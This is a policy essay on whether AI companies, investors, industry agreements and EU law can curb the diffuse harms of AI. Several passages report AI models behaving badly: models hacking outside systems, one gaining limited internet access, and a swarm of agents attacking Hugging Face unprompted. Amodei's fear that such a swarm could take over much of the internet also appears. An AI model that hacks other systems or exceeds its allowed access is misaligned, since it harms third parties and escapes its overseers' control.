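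Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which Reuters described, set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospectuses normally list everything that could go wrong, partly because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company concealed, so the warning is weak evidence either of unusual candour or that the company puts money first. Telling investors about a danger helps protect a company legally, but having identified a danger to the public in its own research often counts against it. Prospectuses also concentrate on risks to the business, so a flood of papers at arXiv would belong in one only if it threatened sales.

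On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that the report came out while Altman was on stage presenting a range of more autonomous products. Every large company receives warnings about dangers that never materialize, and the correct warnings are easier to identify afterwards. But OpenAI's own safety framework names this kind of danger, and executives reportedly still dismissed the warnings, so a warning about entry-level jobs would probably have been even easier to dismiss.

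### What AI companies have held back

Companies have also given up money when they thought a danger was serious. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence and confirmed a large improvement in exploiting software flaws, but was less sure of the improvement in finding them. Two months later Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to everyone, with added safeguards. The delay cost Anthropic some sales, though the restricted release probably also won it goodwill among large customers.

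After a two-week pause in August, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. This was a real setback for a company in a close race. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same, so competition does not make all unilateral restraint impossible.

However, all of these decisions were about hacking or models escaping control, and none was a response to lost jobs, weaker skills or overloaded institutions. In each case staff could describe what a particular model had done or could do, and a bad outcome might have ruined the company's reputation within days.

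A few older cases come closer to diffuse harm, including OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police until there was a national law. They were responding to worries about mass surveillance and racial bias, which build up over many uses by many police forces. But selling facial recognition to police was a tiny part of these companies' business, and public anger made it unattractive to continue.

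Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, gave up more. In October 2025 it announced that it would no longer allow people under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Its chief executive said minors made up less than 10% of its users. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is arguably a diffuse harm, but families had already sued the company over teenagers' deaths, and legislators were considering restrictions. Its decision resembles Meta's record more than that of a company acting on its own research without outside pressure.

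### What company law allows

American law gives directors more freedom than Friedman's doctrine does, though executives sometimes say that it obliges them to maximise profit. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made honestly, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), a shareholder sued because the Chicago Cubs refused to install lights and play baseball at night, when more people could come. The team's president thought night games would be bad for the surrounding neighbourhood. An Illinois court refused to intervene, and suggested that a declining neighbourhood might eventually hurt the club.

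The directors of an AI developer could defend a limit on its research agent in much the same way, by arguing that angering universities would be bad for business. They would be in legal trouble only if they openly rejected their shareholders' interests. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware court ruled against Craigslist's controlling owners, who had defended their treatment of a minority shareholder as a way to protect the site's public-service culture from the pursuit of profit. Directors who don't control their company are therefore much more likely to be replaced for holding back a product than to be successfully sued for it.

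The law requires directors to do very little about the cumulative social effects of their company's products. They must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's compliance with the law, especially where its central risks lie. After contaminated ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the maker's directors in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) because the board apparently had no system for overseeing food safety. A board might face a similar suit if it never asked about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, but probably not if it never asked about the load on journal referees, because adding to that load is legal.

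Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. This gives the directors a better defence if they sacrifice profit, but hardly anyone can sue them if they don't. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors weigh these interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At a private company worth $2 trillion, a 2% stake would be $40 billion. Even a shareholder who qualifies will usually lose if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. The moderators at arXiv might be among the people materially affected, but that gives them no right to sue.

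Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Trustees who thought the board was neglecting a social harm could replace some of its members without asking shareholders who wanted faster growth. But under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and only the company and certain long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's terms.

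A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and held about 26% of the operating company's shares after a reorganisation in October 2025. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety and security committee can stop a release. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated these terms, can enforce them. That is a considerable advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, because the attorneys general answer to the public. But "safety and security" would have to be read very broadly for the rule to cover effects on entry-level jobs, and public officials may hesitate to order such a valuable company to earn less.

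The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI is a reason to be cautious about all these structures. The nonprofit board had full legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without employees and investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Trustees or a foundation will find it easier to insist on a modest change than on one that makes most of the staff poorer. Modest changes may be enough to address some diffuse harms. Staff would probably not revolt over a limit on manuscripts per account, for example.

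### Investors who own the whole market

Some investors have a financial reason to care about how one company affects others. A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension fund, that holds shares in nearly every listed company. If one of those companies pollutes a river and another has to clean the water, the investor loses money on its shares in the second company. The legal scholar Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such investors could therefore gain by pressing oil companies to cut emissions, even if the oil companies lost money.

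Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and one of those companies, an AI developer, could change its agent in a way that would reduce its profit by $100 million but save everyone else $300 million. If all the savings went to other listed companies, the fund would lose $1 million on the developer and gain $3 million on the others, so it should press for the change. If only $60 million went to listed companies and the rest to schools, volunteers and public agencies, the fund would still lose $1 million but gain only $600,000, so it would do better without the change.

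Universal owners therefore care about harms to business but have no financial reason to care about arXiv's moderators. They may even benefit from job losses, because lower wages often mean higher profits. In the layoff trap model, they would want less automation, but only because firms lose more in sales than they save by automating. Universal owners also have a lot of money in the AI boom, so a slowdown would cut the value of their portfolios before any social benefit appeared. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could account for as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027.

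Votes on shareholder proposals are a limited test of how these investors behave, since most of the proposals have only asked for reports. In 2024 a union federation asked Apple and Netflix to publish how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. The proposals received 37.5% of the votes at Apple and about 43% at Netflix, which is high for a proposal that management opposes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British investor Legal & General, both close to being universal owners, backed the Apple proposal. At Meta, a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation got about 17%. Zuckerberg controls around three-fifths of Meta's votes, so support among the other shareholders must have been at least 40%.

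The largest universal owners were much less willing. Vanguard, which manages index funds for millions of savers, voted on 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies in the year to June 2024 and supported none of them. Such managers may think the proposals are badly written. They also earn fees on the money they manage and compete on low costs, and a manager that paid for a thorough study of AI's effects would share the benefit with every rival that held the same stocks. Pressing a whole industry to slow down is also legally risky. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their holdings in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal.

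The votes took place before the alarms of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders then. Larger funds may take a different view once they own shares in both companies. So far, though, the universal owner argument better describes a motive that some investors ought to have than what the largest investors do.

### The price at which companies stop

Most of the cases above are consistent with a simple rule that a company will fix a diffuse harm if the fix doesn't reduce use or revenue too much. Testing this rule requires knowing how large a loss companies have been willing to accept. Companies often have these figures already, because they use A/B tests to measure the loss from a safer version. An investigator with access to a company's records could list every fix that staff proposed for a diffuse harm, the predicted loss, and whether managers adopted the fix.

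If managers had accepted fixes that reduced use by 3% when no lawsuit, regulator or newspaper was pressing them, incentives would leave companies a useful amount of freedom. If they had rejected almost every fix that reduced use by more than 0.1%, a duty to study cumulative effects would change little unless somebody outside the company could act on the results. The list would have to include ideas that staff dropped before testing, because people learn what their managers will refuse. Facebook supplies two entries, the angry face change, which did not reduce use, and the reshare boost, which Zuckerberg kept. The pending lawsuits may reveal more.

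Comparing such lists across companies would also show whether ownership matters. Anthropic has its trust, OpenAI has its Foundation, Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Microsoft is a listed company with no controlling shareholder. If the first two regularly accepted larger losses to reduce similar harms, that would suggest their unusual structures help. Anthropic's records from before and after it sells shares to the public would be especially useful, because its products and stated mission would be much the same in both periods.

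Meta's settlement offers a quicker test. The company has agreed to a daily time limit for children in nearly every American state, and will soon know what the limit costs and whether it helps. No American settlement requires the same limit for children in Brazil or India. If the limit helps American teenagers, Meta will have to decide whether to extend it to countries where it isn't required.

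## Can companies set a common course by agreement?

A company that won't give up sales on its own might do so if its rivals did the same. Since September 2026, the heads of the leading AI developers have said they want such an arrangement, and their companies have signed public declarations about safety. By early December, outside evaluators were working inside two of the companies, but the developers had no common limit on how fast they could develop AI. Nearly all their promises concerned acute harms.

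### Amodei's three steps

The first pressure came from staff. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the people building AI increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

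On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He believed that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk, though he thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had.

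His first step is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The other steps depend on this one, because a company has little reason to respect a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals respect theirs. Anthropic committed to this step alone and called on governments to require it of the others.

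In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Amodei thought the easiest of these would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected that getting everyone to test models before release would be harder, and limiting how fast AI improves itself harder still.

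The leaders of the other three top developers replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman agreed 90 minutes later and soon said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the three said how much they were willing to slow down. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they had been seeking favourable regulation or trying to influence the midterm elections.

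### How much time the lead over China allows

Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead their Chinese competitors. This limit is tighter than it may seem, because the lead is a fixed amount of time and a slowdown gradually uses it up.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and they slow down so that a year's worth of progress takes 18 months. If Chinese developers keep up the original pace, they catch up in two years. If the Americans slow down less, so that a year's worth of progress takes 14 months, the lead lasts nearly five years. In both cases American AI ends up eight months behind where it would otherwise have been, and any further delay would put China ahead. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports partly because a longer lead would let American developers delay more before China caught up.

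Eight months could be very useful to a team fixing a security flaw, and arXiv could have used that time to recruit moderators. But it wouldn't be nearly enough for a profession to work out how to train its juniors once AI does the junior work. So unless China joins in, pacing can help mainly with problems that people can solve quickly.

### What the companies have signed

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the accord, a developer should monitor what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal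 team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works, and independent directors should receive all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei described it to journalists as only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

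The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

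At the end of November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026) sets them out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test these models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
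3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a developer might have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that didn't go along with the others could endanger the public. Congress has not yet passed a law to replace self-regulation.

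### What they had done by December

The first of Amodei's original steps is under way. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and four outside organisations are assessing OpenAI from within. The second step has led to promises to meet and share alerts, but not to an agreed pace. On the third, the White House has moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but would not slow anyone down.

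Anthropic has also adopted a limited version of its own speed limit. After training a model, it now waits 14 days before letting that model do research to improve future models. For a company that trained a new model every three months, this would lengthen the cycle by about 15% at most, and by less if safety tests already took two weeks. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and its work on alignment. This delay is a larger sacrifice in a close race, but Anthropic made it without an agreement with anyone else, so it could reverse the decision without breaking one.

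The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Amodei's "race to the top" is real but that the "top" is still woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. A binding agreement would be most useful when Anthropic would not otherwise do the right thing.

### Where work, knowledge and social life come in

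The White House accord names cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Amodei's proposed government tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other dangers to national security. Neither includes a test for effects on employment, learning or public knowledge. The Paris Call's promises are about testing and serious incidents, and harms spread across many people rarely produce such incidents.

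Amodei's September essay lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI and argues that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate. But he has not proposed that developers agree among themselves to do anything about jobs. His June proposals on job losses were for governments to carry out, and according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), they included wage insurance and perhaps a universal basic income.

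Slower progress might still reduce diffuse harms as a side effect, since schools and employers would have longer to adapt to each new generation of models. But much of the harm comes from models already on sale. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Under such a limit, companies could still sell today's models to ten times as many people, and a company that can't win customers with a better model may try harder to win them with a cheaper one. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays only the company's own research, so it gives archives and schools no advance notice.

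Embedded evaluators could help more directly if a few economists or education researchers joined them. This would cost the companies little and wouldn't require anyone to slow down.

### Why antitrust law makes a slowdown suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic offence is a cartel, in which rivals agree to sell less so they can charge more. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly can hurt customers in much the same way, because they pay the same price for a worse model than they would have had under competition.

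Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety doesn't fit easily into this comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was harmful.

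There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big car makers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. If companies may agree to slow a technology whenever they say this serves the public, some will slow technologies the public needs.

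Even a weak case can frighten a company, because a plaintiff who wins collects triple damages. If 20 million subscribers showed that a slowdown cost each of them $3 a month for a year, their damages would be $720 million. The court would triple that to $2.16 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing, which don't restrict output.

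### The exemption and the lawsuit

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. Some senators had tried to attach an exemption to the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

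Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order ending the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and the request for an exemption proves that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

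The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and after the engineers' case they may not need to. Their harder task is to prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully do the same thing for separate reasons, and praising a rival's essay doesn't amount to agreeing to sell a worse product. The companies' weeks of private work together look more like coordination, but if they only discussed how to test models, they didn't restrict anything. Antitrust class actions usually take many months to reach a first ruling on whether they can go ahead, so the companies will probably have to plan their next models without an answer.

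### Does existing law leave enough room?

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption, though at least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies started weighing competition against safety, they would soon weigh it against every fashionable social goal. Many would still welcome guidance from the agencies, and a company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan.

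Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse". But Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies wanted one. An article in the legal publication Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety collaboration as it has protected sharing information about cyberattacks, or that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

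These views are partly about different agreements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Existing law probably lets developers share test methods, warn each other about incidents and give the same evaluators access. Courts also let rivals lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A private agreement on how fast to improve models is legally much riskier, and guidance from an agency might not protect it from a consumer's lawsuit. If a law set the pace, the companies could obey it without agreeing on anything, so they need an exemption mainly if they want to set the pace themselves.

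An exemption alone might not entrench the four leading developers, because if only they slowed down, smaller companies would catch up. The leaders' position would be much safer if new regulations also held back the smaller companies, which is why Ferguson was suspicious of their asking for both an exemption and regulation.

Antitrust law would also treat agreements about diffuse harms differently depending on what the companies promised. Developers could probably agree to give archives and schools early warning of new products, or to send usage totals to a research body that would combine them before publishing them. But if they agreed to cap the number of manuscripts an account could draft, or to stop selling agents that replace junior staff, they would be agreeing to sell less. Antitrust law is therefore the biggest obstacle where a diffuse harm can be reduced only by using the product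 less.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the late 1980s the main American trade association made all its members join a programme called Responsible Care, with codes of conduct on pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours. At first the programme had no outside inspections and hardly any penalties for members that did badly.

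King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic releases from more than 3,000 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. The programme also contained a disproportionate number of heavy polluters. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

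Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both published in 2013, covered 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, but reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants each year, or 69%. These figures depend on assumptions about why companies joined. If they are roughly right, the same voluntary programme reduced acute harms but not a diffuse one. A plausible reason is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and attract press coverage, while a little extra pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

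### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators had more success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of that year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years, and the institute grades the plant on what they find. It shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but doesn't publish them, so that staff will speak frankly.

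The best-known account of the institute is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. After a large accident at one plant, American law may also require every operator to pay up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns.

The institute could also put pressure on a company that ran its plant badly. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years, and after the shutdown it sent the owner's board a letter so harsh that the company's top executives soon left. Poor grades from the institute can also raise a company's insurance costs. And because the regulator can close a plant, every company has a reason to take the institute's private criticism seriously.

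Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. It is hard to tell how much the institute contributed, because the regulator also became stricter, operators gained experience, and there were no non-members for comparison. Years of inspections failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Still, most people who have studied the institute consider it a success.

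### Which conditions hold for AI

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None at first | Regular visits to every plant | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, for acute dangers |
| Penalties | Hardly any | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs, possible closure by the regulator | Mainly bad publicity |
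| Shared loss from one company's failure | Some, through reputation | Large, through public fear and a shared bill | Probably large for a disaster, weaker for diffuse harm |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak in the early years | Very strong |

For acute harms, AI companies share some of the conditions that made the nuclear institute work. A disastrous attack by one company's agents would probably bring strict rules for every company, and Amodei urges every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. But nuclear operators in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers. As their plants became safer, they also produced more electricity, whereas pacing means giving customers less than they would otherwise get. AI companies therefore have a stronger reason to cheat and a bigger problem with antitrust law.

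Fewer of these conditions hold for diffuse harms. Inspection could carry over fairly easily, since evaluators could track how research agents or hiring tools are used as well as test for hacking. Penalties would be harder, because somebody has to decide which company has done badly, and nobody can trace a particular missing job to one company the way an inspector can find a sleeping operator.

Shared loss is also weaker, though not absent. Amodei has called opposition to new data centres largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, every developer suffers when the public blames AI for lost jobs, whichever company's products did more of the damage. That gives the companies a common interest in reducing such harms, but the harm to them would build slowly, and each could hope that the others would address the problem. As in the five-developer example, no agreement will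 help if outsiders bear so much of the harm that the companies are better off doing nothing about it.

Companies are therefore most likely to agree on measures against diffuse harms that require little of them, such as common categories for usage data, advance notice to the institutions that will have to cope with a product, or a joint fund for research. A legislature or an archive could use the information to decide its own course, though the agreement wouldn't set one for society.

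### Tests of an agreement

Anthropic's postponed training run offers a small test within weeks. If a rival releases a clearly better model in December and Anthropic still waits until January, its restraint will have survived some competition. A stronger test would be whether several developers who had accepted a written numerical limit, checked by an inspector, kept to it when one of them could take the lead by breaking it.

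The companies could resolve some of the legal uncertainty by sending the Justice Department a narrow agreement, such as one to share usage data, and asking whether it would object. In 2020, during the pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer such requests about health and safety within seven days. If the department didn't object, developers could no longer cite antitrust law as a reason to withhold the data, though an objection would show that their fear of the law has some basis.

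Researchers could also repeat King and Lenox's comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta didn't. If researchers recorded now what each company tests and discloses, they could see in a year or two whether the signatories had improved faster. With so few companies the result would only be suggestive, and the signatories may have been planning to improve anyway.

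None of this would show whether companies can agree on how to address a diffuse harm, because nobody has yet asked them to. arXiv could publicly ask the leading developers for three months' notice of any new research agent, and for a common cap on the number of manuscripts each account can draft. Giving notice would require them to give up a little secrecy, while the cap would reduce their sales and might need a government's approval. If they refused even to give notice, it would be hard to believe that they would ever agree to a greater sacrifice.

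## Can public rules make the path a deliberate choice?

A law could impose a limit that companies are unwilling, or legally unable, to agree on among themselves. But the cumulative path is a deliberate choice only if a public body knows the combined effect of many products, has the power to change it, and answers to the public for the result. Most AI laws address one product or one company at a time. European law comes closest to addressing the combined effect. American environmental officials wrote a rule for this kind of problem in 1978 and withdrew it in 2025.

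### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each must assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it, both every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act lists four areas of risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public debate; and health, including the well-being of minors. Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures to reduce these risks, such as redesigning a feature. An outside auditor checks the company's work, the company publishes the results, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

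This is a legal duty to consider diffuse harms, though jobs are not on the list. But each assessment must be "specific to their services". A teenager who spends 75 minutes a day on each of four apps spends five hours in total, but each company assesses only its own 75 minutes.

The Act has two provisions for risks that several services share. A board of national regulators publishes a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and the best remedies. The Commission can also invite several companies to draw up a joint, voluntary code of conduct with specific measures and regular reporting.

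Nineteen services published their first risk assessments in late 2024. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls them an important step towards transparency. The assessments give less information about whether the remedies work. YouTube considered whether its design could contribute to addictive behaviour in children and pointed to its screen-time tools, but the institute notes that it didn't say whether those tools reduced the risk.

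ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) examined three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Each report ran to more than 100 pages but rarely gave the thresholds or data behind its ratings, and the content hardly improved from year to year. ECNL, which campaigns for stricter assessments, is less convincing when it contrasts TikTok's claim that its automated moderation is over 98% accurate with the 43% of appealed decisions that TikTok reversed. Both figures can be right, because people mostly appeal decisions they think were wrong, though TikTok could have explained this in its report.

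Adding the reports together is harder. Watolla (2026) points out in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that Snapchat rates the severity of a risk on a three-point scale, Pinterest uses four points, Meta and TikTok use five, and Google uses no scale. The regulators' first overview mostly summarised what the companies had published, without establishing which risks were most common or which remedies worked. X described itself as part of a "multi-platform risk environment". Watolla reads this as an attempt to shift responsibility onto bad actors, but it is also a good explanation of why separate reports can't show the total risk.

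On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users, and that the duties may not extend to ordinary chat. OpenAI might have to assess chat as a "related system". Otherwise the Act would cover a student's request for essay sources, but perhaps not a request to write the essay.

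The designation also lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers who requested such data from both companies could estimate their combined effect, which would be only part of the industry's total but would not appear in either company's own assessment.

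### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly. Its *Article 3* limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of harm to health, safety, rights or "the society as a whole".

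The first condition excludes many cumulative effects, even though the reference to society sounds broad. Such effects tend to grow as an ability becomes cheap and common. When only the newest models could draft a paper in a few hours, the flood of papers at arXiv might have counted as a systemic risk. Once dozens of ordinary models can do the same, the flood may be larger, but it will no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

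Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include public mental health, economic security and concentration of power. Under the code, they should take account of trends in adoption, and possible sources of risk include interactions with other AI systems and the number of users. A conscientious developer could therefore use the code to investigate how AI is affecting entry-level jobs. But the developer is the first to judge whether such a risk qualifies. The independent experts who led the drafting have also urged the Commission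 to apply these duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

The European Union's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, Article 27 of the Act, places a separate duty on deployers that are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, or firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how people can complain.

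These assessments cover one system at a time. A city might use one AI system to judge benefit claims, another to allocate school places and a third to hire staff. It could write three satisfactory assessments without asking whether the same families did badly under all three systems. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to write an assessment, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk.

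Deployers must send their results to a national authority, which could compare them, though Article 27 doesn't require it to. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that member states may demand more than the article's minimum. Authorities have nothing to compare yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed deployers' duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

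### American state laws and federal proposals

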